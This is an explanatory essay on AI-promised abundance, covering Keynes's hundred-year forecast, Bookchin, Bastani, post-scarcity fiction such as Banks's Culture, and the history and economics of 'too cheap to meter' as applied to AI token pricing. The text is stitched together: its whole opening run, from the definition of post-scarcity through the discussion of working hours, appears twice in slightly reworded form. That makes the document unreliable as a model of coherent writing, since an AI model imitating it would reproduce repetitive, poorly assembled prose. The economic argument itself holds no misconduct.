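# "Post-scarcity" and "too cheap to meter": the promise of abundance from AI

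## What post-scarcity means, and how economists, radicals and novelists imagined it

Post-scarcity is a condition in which most goods need so little human labour that everyone can have them free or nearly free. For most of a century the idea belonged to speculative economists, anarchists and science-fiction writers. Some heads of AI companies now say their own technology may bring it about within a couple of decades. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, speaks of "radical abundance", in which "things don't have to be zero sum" (eWeek, *Google's Hassabis*). In a post, he asked what new economic models would "help everyone thrive in a post-scarcity world" (reproduced in Reece, 2026). Elon Musk, who heads Tesla and SpaceX, told the British prime minister in 2023 that AI could create a future with "no scarcity of goods or services" and a "universal high income" (Fortune, 2023). Two years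 later he said on a podcast that money "disappears as a concept" and that work will become optional in less than twenty years, perhaps in as few as ten (Royle, 2025, *Bad luck, six-figure earners*).

The promise of abundance from AI combines four claims, any of which could be false even if the others were true: that intelligence is becoming nearly free, that cheap intelligence makes other things cheap, that people in general would share the result, and that they would live well with it. The last two claims are much older than AI.

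### Two senses of the word

Economists call a thing scarce when there is too little of it to satisfy every use people have for it, so that choosing one use means giving up another. This is broader than the everyday sense of "rare". In 1932 Lionel Robbins, of the London School of Economics, defined economics as the study of how people behave when they have many ends and limited means that could serve more than one of them. A rough test of scarcity is whether people would want more of a thing than there is if its price were zero. By this test gold is scarce and air mostly isn't. Time is scarce too, because an afternoon spent on one thing can't be spent on another.

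Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, leaving out what the supplier has already spent on plant and equipment. One more download of a film costs its distributor almost nothing, however much the studio spent on making it. People who argue for post-scarcity usually claim that marginal costs will fall towards zero across much of the economy. This is a weaker claim than that goods will be free, because somebody still has to pay for the plant. Electricity "too cheap to meter", in Lewis Strauss's 1954 phrase, could likewise cost almost nothing per extra unit without being free. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, matters to the argument because the price of almost everything people buy includes the cost of human thought and effort.

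In the strong sense of post-scarcity, nothing needs to be rationed by price, queue or somebody's decision. No technology can deliver that, because each person has only one lifetime and people sometimes want the same seat. Most writers use a weaker sense, in which a society meets everyone's needs, and a large share of their wants, at little or no cost, while some things stay scarce. Musk's forecast about money depends on a future "where anyone can have anything", which is the strong sense. If only the weak sense holds, people still need some way to settle who gets the larger home in the better location, as Royle points out, and money is one such way.

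"Abundance" is a looser term than either. It was already a slogan in the 1930s, and since 2025 it has also been the name of an American policy programme, associated with the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, to build more houses and power lines now.

### Keynes's hundred-year forecast

The best-known forecast of a world without want is *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, which the economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) published during a slump. The essay is informal, having begun in 1928 as a talk to small societies, including one at Winchester College, a boys' school. Its argument is mostly compound interest. Keynes reckoned that ordinary living standards in the civilised centres had fluctuated for some four thousand years without any lasting rise, until capital began to accumulate and inventions to multiply. Capital growing at 2 per cent a year would increase about sevenfold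 in a century, and technical efficiency was improving by more than 1 per cent a year. He therefore expected the standard of life in "progressive countries" to be four to eight times as high by 2030, which implies a plausible growth rate of between 1.4 and 2.1 per cent a year. If there were no important wars and no important increase in population, mankind would by then have solved its "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, or come within sight of solving it.

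Keynes answered the objection that wants have no limit by distinguishing absolute needs from relative ones. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbours have. They feel relative needs only because satisfying those needs puts them above their neighbours. Relative needs may well be insatiable, since they grow as the general standard of living rises. Absolute needs are not, and Keynes thought people might soon satisfy them and prefer to spend their energies on something other than getting more.

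Keynes suggested a fifteen-hour week, or three hours a day, as a way to share out the little work that would remain, because "the old Adam" in people would be miserable with none. He did not calculate that production would require fifteen hours. He worried more about life after scarcity than about reaching it. Mankind's permanent problem, he thought, would be how to use its freedom "to live wisely and agreeably and well". He expected something like a general "nervous breakdown", citing well-off wives who no longer had to cook and mend and could find nothing better to do. He thought the rich were already living the leisured life that others would have later, and that most of those without duties or ties had "failed disastrously" at it.

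Others made similar forecasts, some before Keynes. The Roots of Progress' *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday?* cites the engineer Charles Steinmetz, the designer Buckminster Fuller and a chapter of such forecasts in a 1934 book, *The Economy of Abundance*. Keynes's forecast is the most useful because he gave numbers, and the century it covered is nearly over.

The income forecast came true, despite a world war and a large rise in population. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, calculated that British output per head in 2011 was a little over five times its 1931 level. Beretta, Bariviera and colleagues (2024), in *Productivity and Keynes's 15-Hour Work Week Prediction for 2030*, found that US output per head in 2019 was 6.4 times its 1929 level and was likely to reach 7.3 times that level by 2030.

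The forecast of a fifteen-hour week, or 780 hours a year, failed. JILPT's *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a Japanese research institute's compilation of OECD data, gives 1,796 hours for the United States in 2024, 1,512 for Britain and 1,331 for Germany. The OECD intends these series for tracking one country over time, so the differences between countries mean little, but all three figures are far above 780. The American figure has fallen by less than 5 per cent since 1985. Most of the decline came earlier. Friedman's *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (2015) traces the full-time American week from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970, when it levelled off.

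Friedman bases his explanation on that date. Slow-changing habits or more pleasant jobs cannot easily explain a decline that lasted well over a century and then stopped within a few years. But the distribution of economic growth did change in the early 1970s. The median American family's real income rose by 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973, and by 0.6 per cent a year from then until 2007. At its average growth rate from 1947 to 2012, that income would multiply by about three and a half over a century, less than even Keynes's lower figure. On this account, typical families did not gain the leisure Keynes predicted because their incomes did not grow enough.

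That must be part of the answer, but it doesn't explain the working hours of people whose pay did rise. Crafts found that in Britain highly educated men did more paid work in 2014 than their counterparts had forty years earlier, and slightly more than men with little education. If rising income alone led people to work less, these men should have been the first to cut their hours.

Crafts also argues that weekly working hours are an incomplete measure of leisure because they leave out retirement. Counting retirement, a 20-year-old British man in 2011 could expect 58 per cent more lifetime hours free of paid work than one in 1931, probably more than Keynes would have predicted. Over two-thirds of the gain comes after he stops working, and some of it goes to housework rather than leisure. The need to save for a long retirement also gives people a reason to keep working full weeks until then.

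Beretta and colleagues offer a blunter reason, that productivity is still too low. I calculate from their figures that an American working 780 hours at the hourly productivity of 2019 would produce about 2.3 times what the average worker produced in all of 1929, which I think is more informative than their conclusion.

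## What post-scarcity means, and how economists, radicals and novelists imagined it

Post-scarcity is a condition in which most goods need so little human labour that everyone can have them free or nearly free. For most of a century, the idea was discussed mainly by anarchists, science-fiction writers and economists speculating about the future. Some heads of AI companies now say their own technology may bring it about within a couple of decades. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, speaks of "radical abundance", in which "things don't have to be zero sum" (eWeek, *Google's Hassabis*). In a post that Reece (2026) reproduces, he asked what new economic models would "help everyone thrive in a post-scarcity world". Elon Musk, who heads Tesla and SpaceX, told the British prime minister in 2023 that AI could create a future with "no scarcity of goods or services" and a "universal high income"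 (Fortune, 2023). Two years later, he told a podcast that money "disappears as a concept" and that work becomes optional in less than twenty years, perhaps in as few as ten (Royle, 2025, *Bad luck, six-figure earners*).

The promise of abundance from AI combines four claims: that intelligence is becoming nearly free, that cheap intelligence makes other things cheap, that people at large would share the result, and that they would live well with it. Any one of these could be false even if the others were true. The last two are much older than AI.

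### Two senses of the word

Economists use "scarce" more broadly than its everyday sense of "rare". Lionel Robbins, of the London School of Economics, defined economics in 1932 as the study of how people behave when they have many ends and limited means that could serve more than one of them. In this sense, a thing is scarce when there isn't enough of it for every use people have for it, so choosing one use requires giving up another. A rough test is whether people would want more of it than there is if its price were zero. Gold is scarce by this test, and air mostly isn't. An afternoon is also scarce, because time spent on one activity can't be spent again on another.

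Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, leaving out what the supplier has already spent on plant and equipment. One more download of a film costs its distributor almost nothing, however much the studio spent on making it. Arguments for post-scarcity usually claim that marginal costs will fall towards zero across much of the economy. This is a weaker claim than that goods will be free, because somebody still has to pay for the plant. Electricity could likewise be "too cheap to meter", in Lewis Strauss's phrase of 1954, without being free. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It is relevant because the price of almost everything people buy includes the cost of human thought and effort.

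In the strong sense of post-scarcity, nothing needs rationing, whether by price, by queue or by somebody's decision. No technology can achieve that, because people have limited time and sometimes want the same thing when only one of them can have it. Most writers use a weaker sense, in which a society meets everyone's needs and a large share of their wants at little or no cost, but some things stay scarce. Musk's forecast about money depends on the strong sense, a future "where anyone can have anything". If only the weak sense holds, people still need some way to settle who gets the larger home in the better location, as Royle points out, and money is one way to do that.

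"Abundance" is a looser term than either "post-scarcity" or "too cheap to meter". It was already a slogan in the 1930s, and since 2025 it has also been the name of an American policy programme, associated with the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, to build more houses and power lines now.

### Keynes's hundred-year forecast

*Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (Keynes, 1930), published during a slump, is the best-known forecast of a world without want. John Maynard Keynes first gave it in 1928 as a talk to small societies, including one at Winchester College, a boys' school, and the essay is still as loose as a talk. His argument rests mostly on compound interest. Keynes reckoned that the ordinary standard of life in the civilised centres had seen good and bad periods but no lasting rise for some four thousand years, until capital began to accumulate and inventions to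 multiply. Capital growing at 2 per cent a year would increase about sevenfold in a century, and technical efficiency was improving by more than 1 per cent a year. He therefore predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high by 2030. That implies growth of between 1.4 and 2.1 per cent a year, which is not an extreme assumption. If there were no important wars and no important increase in population, he thought, mankind would by then have solved its "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, or come within sight of solving it.

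Keynes answered the objection that wants have no limit by dividing needs into two kinds. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbours have, but feel relative needs only because meeting those needs puts them above their neighbours. Relative needs may be insatiable, since they rise with the general standard of living. Absolute needs can be satisfied, and Keynes thought people might soon meet them and prefer to spend their energies on something other than getting more.

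Keynes meant the fifteen-hour week as a way to share out the little work that would remain, though it is usually quoted as an estimate of how much work production would require. He thought people would need about three hours a day to stay contented, because "the old Adam" in them would be miserable with no work at all. He worried about the leisure, and expected something like a general "nervous breakdown", citing well-off wives who no longer had to cook and mend and could find nothing better to do. The rich were already living the leisured life he predicted for everyone, and he thought most of those without duties or ties had "failed disastrously" at it. Mankind's permanent problem, he wrote, would be how to use its freedom "to live wisely and agreeably and well".

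Others made forecasts like Keynes's, some of them before he did. The Roots of Progress' *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday?* traces similar forecasts to the engineer Charles Steinmetz and the designer Buckminster Fuller, and finds many of them collected in a 1934 book, *The Economy of Abundance*. Keynes's forecast is the useful one because he attached numbers to it and the hundred years it covered are nearly over.

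The income forecast came true, despite a world war and a large rise in population. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, calculated that British output per head in 2011 was a little over five times its 1931 level. Beretta, Bariviera and colleagues (2024), in *Productivity and Keynes's 15-Hour Work Week Prediction for 2030*, estimated that US output per head in 2019 was 6.4 times its 1929 level and would probably reach 7.3 times that level by 2030.

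The forecast of a 15-hour week, or 780 hours a year, failed. JILPT's *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a Japanese research institute's compilation of OECD data, gives 1,796 hours for the United States in 2024, 1,512 for Britain and 1,331 for Germany. The OECD intends these series for tracking one country over time, so the differences between countries mean little, but all three figures are far above 780. The American figure has fallen by less than 5 per cent since 1985. Most of the decline came earlier. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, traced the full-time American week from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970, where it stayed.

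Friedman bases his explanation on that date. Slow-changing habits or more pleasant jobs cannot easily explain a decline that ran for well over a century and then stopped within a few years. But the distribution of income growth did change in the early 1970s. The real income of the median American family rose by 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973 and by 0.6 per cent a year from then until 2007. At its average growth rate from 1947 to 2012, that income would multiply by about three and a half over a century, which is less than even Keynes's lower figure. On Friedman's account, the typical family's income did not grow enough to bring the leisure that was expected.

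That is probably part of the answer, but it doesn't easily explain the behaviour of people whose pay did rise. Crafts found that in Britain highly educated men did more paid work in 2014 than similar men had forty years earlier, and slightly more than men with little education. If rising income alone led people to work less, highly educated men should have been the first to cut their hours.

Crafts also argues that counting weekly hours misses the free time people gained in retirement. A 20-year-old British man in 2011 could expect 58 per cent more lifetime hours of leisure and housework than one in 1931, probably a bigger rise than Keynes would have predicted. Over two-thirds of the gain comes after he stops working. Having to save for a long retirement also gives people a reason to keep working full weeks until then.

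Beretta and colleagues argue more bluntly that productivity is still too low for a fifteen-hour week. Their own figures only partly support this. At the hourly productivity of 2019, an American working 780 hours a year would produce about 2.3 times what the average worker produced in 1929. Keynes's two forecasts therefore could not both have come true, since fifteen hours a week would not have produced even a fourfold rise. But Americans could, on average, have worked fifteen hours a week at twice the 1929 standard of living, and hardly anyone did. Holt (2024), summarising the economist Jörg Bibow in *A reappraisal of Keynes’s “Economic possibilities for our grandchildren”*, lists the likely motives: people prefer goods to time, firms keep inventing desirable goods, hobbies cost more than conversation, work has become more enjoyable, and relative position matters more to people than Keynes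 hoped. The United States is close to the income at which Keynes expected the economic problem to be over, but few Americans would say that it is.

### The left: the means exist already

Keynes was content to let capitalism run until it had made everyone rich, after which people could recognise the love of money as a "somewhat disgusting morbidity". Radicals did not want to wait that long. In a passage of the *Grundrisse* now known as the "Fragment on Machines", Karl Marx had already imagined automation cutting necessary labour to a minimum and freeing everyone's time for art and science, provided that the hours saved no longer went to capital.

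The American anarchist Murray Bookchin gave the idea its modern name in *Post-Scarcity Anarchism*, a collection of essays published in 1971. Bookchin held that twentieth-century industry could already produce enough, so freedom no longer depended on accumulating more capital. He saw the remaining obstacle as hierarchy, in the form of the state, the boss, and the revolutionary party that proposed to replace them both. Industry, in his view, had expanded for profit at the expense of human needs and the natural world. Without domination, he argued, self-governing local communities could realise the "potentialities latent in a technology of abundance".

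Bookchin underrated the difficulty of choosing. A community with no rulers and excellent machines still has to decide whether its steel goes into a clinic or a bridge, and a federation of communities has to make thousands of such decisions at once. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices do this by gathering scattered knowledge that no committee could collect. Bookchin's best reply is that free people would want fewer and better things, which would make the choices easier. That may be right, but it relies on the same assumption about human wants that Keynes made, and the record of working hours doesn't support it.

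Aaron Bastani, a British journalist, updated the case in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019). Digital files cost almost nothing to copy, and Bastani argues that costs will collapse in the same way for labour through automation, energy through solar power, health through gene editing, food through cultured meat and raw materials through asteroid mining. He argues that private ownership and patents will keep these things artificially expensive without political intervention, so his proposals include free public provision of housing, transport, health care and education.

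Bastani's extrapolation is weak because solar panels and gene sequencing have long records of falling prices, but asteroid metal has no price record. NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission spent more than a billion dollars to bring back about 120 grams of an asteroid in 2023. Bastani's programme would arguably be stronger if it dropped the asteroids and kept the free buses. The buses would still cost money to run, but passengers would ride free because taxpayers had chosen to fund them.

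### Fiction, and what stays scarce

Even in a novel about abundance, the plot usually depends on something that not everyone can have. These novels are therefore useful thought experiments, in which each author makes certain things free and works out what people would still compete for.

The most elaborate of these societies is the Culture, the galactic civilisation in a series of novels by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994), an essay that K. MacLeod posted to an internet newsgroup at Banks's request, explains how it works. Some thirty trillion people live mostly on ships and on Orbitals, ring-shaped artificial worlds millions of kilometres across. Even land is manufactured. Banks reckoned that the matter in one Earth would make 1,500 Orbitals, each with twenty times the Earth's surface area. Factories run themselves, using machines too simple to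 be conscious, so the system exploits neither people nor AIs. Human labour survives as "something indistinguishable from play, or a hobby". The Culture has no money or laws. Rude people stop getting invitations to parties, and a drone follows a murderer for life to prevent a second killing.

Banks answers the allocation problem that troubles Bookchin's anarchism with the Minds, immensely capable AIs that run the ships and most of the Orbitals. Any citizen may call a referendum, and each has one vote, but machines usually carry out the result. It is unclear how much these votes matter. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* describes the Minds as governing the worlds where citizens live, and Banks himself gives humans aboard a starship a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Material goods are abundant, but power and usefulness have become scarce for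 humans. Banks thought his citizens would find a life of pure enjoyment slightly empty, so he gave them Contact, a service that meddles benevolently in poorer civilisations, to let them at least feel useful at second hand.

In *Look to Windward* (2000), Banks tested the arrangement with a concert. A celebrated composer is to conduct his new symphony in an arena with limited places, though anyone on the Orbital can experience a flawless transmission. People who have never wanted for anything begin to barter favours, invitations and sex for tickets, and one character observes that they have more or less reinvented money. The joke makes economic sense because attending when others cannot is a positional good, one whose value depends on others not having it, and producing more of everything else does not increase its supply.

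*Star Trek* also makes some things abundant and leaves others scarce. Its replicators turn energy into food and objects on demand, and Earth has given up money. But a starship still has only one captain, and Captain Picard's family has a vineyard in France that other families do not. The Ferengi, a species of traders, use latinum as currency, which works because replicators cannot copy it.

*Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* (2003), by the Canadian novelist Cory Doctorow, centres on the competition that remains when material goods are free and death is reversible. People compete for whuffie, a running public measure of how much others esteem them. Whuffie gets people better tables and the attention of strangers, and the narrator becomes an outcast when he loses his. Doctorow did not see this as a blueprint, though some readers did. In a 2016 column for the magazine *Locus*, he argued that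 reputation would make a terrible currency because, like money, it accumulates with those who already have it, and because it leaves unpopular people at the mercy of the crowd.

Damon Knight's *A for Anything* (1961) is the bleakest of these experiments. An inventor posts strangers a device, the Gismo, that copies any object, including another Gismo. Goods lose their value almost overnight and society collapses. Only other people's labour is still worth owning, so those who command force take slaves and then copy them. Free goods do not make people equal in the novel, because power depends on controlling labour, which is still scarce. Knight's premise is nearly the reverse of the AI promise, since the Gismo makes material things free but leaves labour scarce, whereas AGI would make labour cheap but people would still have to find land, metal and energy.

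The AI industry's leaders cite Banks far more readily than Knight. In 2018 Musk wrote of being "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks", a remark Carroll quotes with some exasperation in *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks*. SpaceX has named craft after the Culture's ships, and in 2025, when explaining why money would disappear, Musk pointed to the Culture as his best "imagining" of the result. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also closed the 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" with the Culture. In the passage, which appears in the MetaFilter thread *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right* (2024), Amodei calls the Culture's values "a winning strategy" because they are the sum of many small decisions with clear moral force.

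Amodei borrows the Culture's ethics, which apply fairly easily outside the novels. Musk borrows its economy, which fits his ideas poorly. Banks wrote the books out of a conviction, which he called "profoundly unfashionable", that a planned economy could be more productive than a market and morally better. A universal high income presupposes incomes, and therefore prices, but the Culture has neither, and nobody in it owns the Minds.

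## "Too cheap to meter": from nuclear power to the price of AI

The claim that intelligence is becoming nearly free is the easiest of the four to test, because companies sell AI at published prices. Its defenders often say intelligence is becoming "too cheap to meter", a phrase from the early years of nuclear power. The phrase is an odd choice, because nuclear electricity never became that cheap and people now quote the phrase mainly as a failed prediction.

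### What Strauss predicted

On 16 September 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a gathering of science writers in New York that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also predicted effortless travel under the seas, an end to great regional famines, and far longer lives once science understood ageing. He presented these as his own forecasts because he thought a government agency should not make any.

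Strauss didn't say what would generate the electricity, and people have argued about it ever since. Some defenders of the nuclear industry hold that he meant fusion, the joining of light atoms, rather than fission, the splitting of heavy atoms that powers every commercial nuclear plant. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, made the fullest case for this in 1980. Strauss championed the commission's fusion research, but it was still secret in 1954, so he could not have named it even if he had it in mind.

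Thomas Wellock, the historian who wrote the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, found nothing in Strauss's papers to support the fusion theory. Staff suggestions for the speech concerned the civilian reactor programme, declassification and medical isotopes. A few days after the speech, reporters on the radio programme "Meet the Press" asked Strauss about the phrase and about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors. He replied that his children and grandchildren would have electricity too cheap to meter, as water already was, and that the day might be "close at hand". When he could finally discuss fusion in public, in August 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect. If he had meant fusion in the speech, he would have been hinting at great hopes for a technology he was openly cautious about a year later. Wellock's conclusion that Strauss meant fission,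 but did not speak for the industry, is much more plausible.

The utilities disliked the phrase from the start. William Laurence, science reporter of the *New York Times*, had taken it to mean that nuclear fuel would soon cost almost nothing. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called the idea "a myth", because fuel accounted for only a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel makes up a fifth of the bill, free fuel cuts the bill by only a fifth. The rest paid for power stations, wires and staff, which a nuclear utility also needs. The trade magazine *Electrical World* complained that the "delusion" would make it harder to explain to customers what they were paying for. Opponents of nuclear power later used the phrase as proof that the industry had promised the impossible, and in 2003 Donald Hintz, chairman of the Nuclear Energy Institute, was still complaining that it had "plagued"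 the industry.

### Cheap, unmetered and free

Strauss's comparison with water is more precise than his slogan. Most New York households in 1954 had no water meter, but their water was not free. They paid a flat charge that depended on the size of the building, however much water they used.

A supplier gains by removing a meter only if running the meter costs more than supplying the extra use it prevents. Suppose a meter costs $20 a year to read and bill, and a household without one would use 1,000 more units a year. If each unit costs the supplier 1 cent, the extra use costs $10, so the meter isn't worth having. At 5 cents a unit, the extra use costs $50, and the supplier keeps the meter. The extra use also costs $50 if each unit still costs 1 cent but the household would use 5,000 more. Something extremely cheap can therefore still be worth metering if some customers would use enormous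 amounts of it.

### Altman borrows the phrase

In July 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, presented a small new model, GPT-4o mini, as a step "towards intelligence too cheap to meter". AI companies measure use in tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words, and OpenAI charged 15 cents per million tokens of input to the model.

Altman's essay *Three Observations*, from February 2025, makes the argument behind the phrase without using it. He wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. His example was a 150-fold drop in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. This looks like a slip, because at list prices GPT-4o was only four to six times cheaper than GPT-4. The 150-fold figure fits GPT-4o mini, which matched the original GPT-4 on some tests and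 fell short on others. How fast AI is getting cheaper therefore depends a good deal on which models one treats as equivalent.

In June 2025, Altman used the slogan as a forecast in *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp." He argued that as the production of data centres becomes automated, the cost of intelligence should approach the cost of electricity. He put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy the electricity for about 29,000 such queries, so ordinary chat would be close to free if the forecast held. But electricity is itself almost always metered, so its cost is a strange standard for "too cheap to meter."

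Altman seemed to recognise the difficulty at an infrastructure summit held by the investment firm BlackRock in March 2026. According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*, he expected OpenAI to sell intelligence "on a meter", much as utilities sell power and water. He also said that OpenAI wanted to make it too cheap to meter, "to borrow an old phrase from the energy industry that didn't quite work". These aims contradict each other if taken literally, but not if "too cheap to meter" just means very cheap, which is probably how most people in the industry use it.

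### The price of a fixed capability

Measuring whether AI is getting cheaper requires holding its quality constant, since a token from a new model may be worth far more than one from an old model. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates on each of five benchmarks, or standard tests, covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. By their reckoning, this is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries.

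Their main example is a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75 per cent on it at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did as well for 0.04 cents a question. That is a 725-fold drop, or more than 80-fold a year, which is much faster than the average it illustrates. The difference is partly due to timing. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that a company can charge a premium while it alone offers some level of performance, and that competition then removes the premium.

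At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, arrived at a slower decline of five- to tenfold a year. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price at which anyone sold them, for models on sale between April 2024 and November 2025. They then fitted an equation of the form

log(cost of running the test) = a + b × (score, rescaled) + c × (time)

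in which c gives the yearly change in cost for models with the same score. Their main estimate uses only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. When they included every model, the decline was only about half as fast.

Gundlach and colleagues explain that some older estimates, which ran as high as 1,000-fold a year, were too high for their purposes because they tracked the price per token. Newer "reasoning" models write out long chains of working before they answer, so each token may be cheaper while the answer costs more. Like the MIT result, Epoch's figure of 13-fold is based on the cost of reaching a given score, which may be why the two are much closer. Different tests and dates could explain the remaining gap, and on either estimate the price of a fixed capability is falling very fast.

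Nils Lehr, in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, objected that AI companies have been running at a loss, so some of the fall in prices may be a subsidy from investors that will end. Gundlach and colleagues' results partly answer this objection. The researchers made separate estimates for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition makes it hard for sellers to charge much more than their computing costs. Prices for these models fell only slightly more slowly than prices for closed ones. After also removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the researchers attributed about a threefold fall each year to better software and methods. This suggests that subsidies may well exaggerate the trend but can't account for most of it.

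A second comment on the article is harder to answer. A benchmark ends when the model responds, but a business also pays for failed attempts, software to check the work, and the person who approves it. Those costs probably fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year, and neither group measured them.

### The price of the best result

Costs have risen, however, for people who want the best available answer. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning. On the science exam, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending on each run. In one extreme case they cite, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a model on a set of visual puzzles.

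The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this kind of progress brings a lasting cost, because a company pays to train a model once but pays for inference, or running the trained model, every time somebody uses it. Epoch AI replied that the cost may not last long, since the price of reaching any given level of capability falls so quickly. This is a good reply for someone who can wait, but it is less help to a company whose competitor is using the best model today.

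The most expensive single result with a known price is in mathematics. In September 2026, a team of OpenAI's AI agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. The result came about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agent. Altman discussed the work with John Collison of the payments company Stripe in *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), an episode of the podcast Cheeky Pint. According to Huxiu's *山姆·奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of the conversation, he estimated the computing cost at about $10 million for the proof and hundreds of millions of dollars for OpenAI's mathematical research as a whole.

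The estimate is believable. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems they attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About 130 billion of those tokens were for Navier–Stokes, and would cost $6.5 million at the same price. OpenAI used an internal model whose running costs are not public, so the agreement is only rough.

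Altman told Collison he would bet that OpenAI could prove the result again a year later for a hundredth of the cost, thanks to smarter models and better ways of organising the agents. A hundredfold fall in a year would be much faster than Epoch's average of 13-fold, but not far above the 75-fold rate at which prices fall just after a model first reaches a new level. If he is right, the proof will cost about $100,000 in September 2027, though OpenAI will presumably be spending millions on harder problems by then.

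### Why the meter stays

In the same interview Altman gave what may be the best reason to expect metering to continue. A few years ago, he said, it was difficult to usefully spend more than a dollar of computing on one problem. Now a user can set 10,000 teams of agents to work at once, and the amount worth spending on a single problem is growing exponentially. He added that if one company can put $10,000 of computing into a contest and its rival can put in $100,000, the outcome is obvious. When the aim is to beat somebody else, cheaper computing doesn't reduce the amount worth buying, because the rival can buy more of it too.

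Consumption is already extremely uneven. *Sam Altman admits AI token costs are becoming 'a huge issue'* (Morales, 2026) reports that OpenAI's heaviest user now consumes about 100 billion tokens a month, up from about 100,000 for the heaviest user six and a half years earlier. At 70 cents per million tokens, the earlier user would cost 7 cents a month, too little to be worth metering, while the current one would cost $70,000.

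OpenAI has tried selling AI in a way that was unmetered but not particularly cheap. At the end of 2024 it introduced a $200-a-month subscription with unlimited use of its latest model. Altman had chosen the price himself and expected to make money, but Fortune (2025) reported that the plan was losing money. The Decoder's *OpenAI considers usage-based pricing for ChatGPT* (2025) reports that around the same time Altman said many customers wanted to pay according to use, since they might need $1,000 of computing one month and very little the next. By 2026, Futurism reported, OpenAI and several competitors were debating whether to replace flat subscriptions with billing by the token.

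Metering has also spread to ordinary business software. The *2026 Summer Business Spending Report* (2026) from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, found that products billed by use accounted for 36 per cent of what businesses spent on AI features added to existing software, up from 24 per cent a year before.

Altman dislikes the token as a unit of sale, and the pricing section of the Cheeky Pint interview is titled "Token pricing is fake". According to Huxiu, OpenAI planned to charge for its next model by the task instead, at a single price, but customers objected strongly. They preferred to pay by the token, even if the model padded its work and the total came out higher, because they did not trust a price they could not break down. Besides letting the supplier limit waste, a meter lets the customer check the bill, which is a reason for metering that Strauss's phrase leaves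 out.

Some large customers have accepted another arrangement that lets them pay only when the AI completes a task, such as dealing with a customer's complaint, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. The bill no longer depends on tokens, but someone still has to count the completed tasks.

### Falling prices and flat spending

Whether cheaper AI leads people to spend less on it depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises for each 1% fall in price. Suppose a firm spends $100 a month on 100 million tokens at $1 per million, and the price halves. If the firm then uses 150 million tokens, its spending falls to $75, which implies an elasticity of about 0.6. At 200 million tokens its spending stays at $100 (an elasticity of exactly 1), and at 300 million it rises to $150 (about 1.6). If use varies with the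 price to the power −e, spending varies with the price to the power 1 − e, so a price cut lowers spending when the elasticity e is below 1, leaves it unchanged at 1 and raises it above 1.

AI executives and investors often answer worries about falling prices by citing the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper steam power found so many new uses. Greater use of steam power was to be expected once it became cheaper, but the rise in coal use was surprising because engines needed less coal to do the same work. In AI, tokens correspond to steam power, and chips and electricity correspond to coal. A rise in token use after a price cut is ordinary demand. It is a Jevons paradox only if total computing rises even though each token needs less of it. If prices follow costs, this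 requires a price elasticity of demand above one.

Token prices fell steeply in 2026. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, published in September, puts the average price businesses paid at 68 cents per million tokens, down 41 per cent from a peak of $1.15 in March. A month later, Phillips (2026) reported in *The AI boom has a new complication* that Ramp's index was down 48 per cent from a February peak of $1.22, so Ramp had evidently revised its series. An index from the data company Silicon Data had fallen 54 per cent, from $2.07 in late May to just under a dollar.

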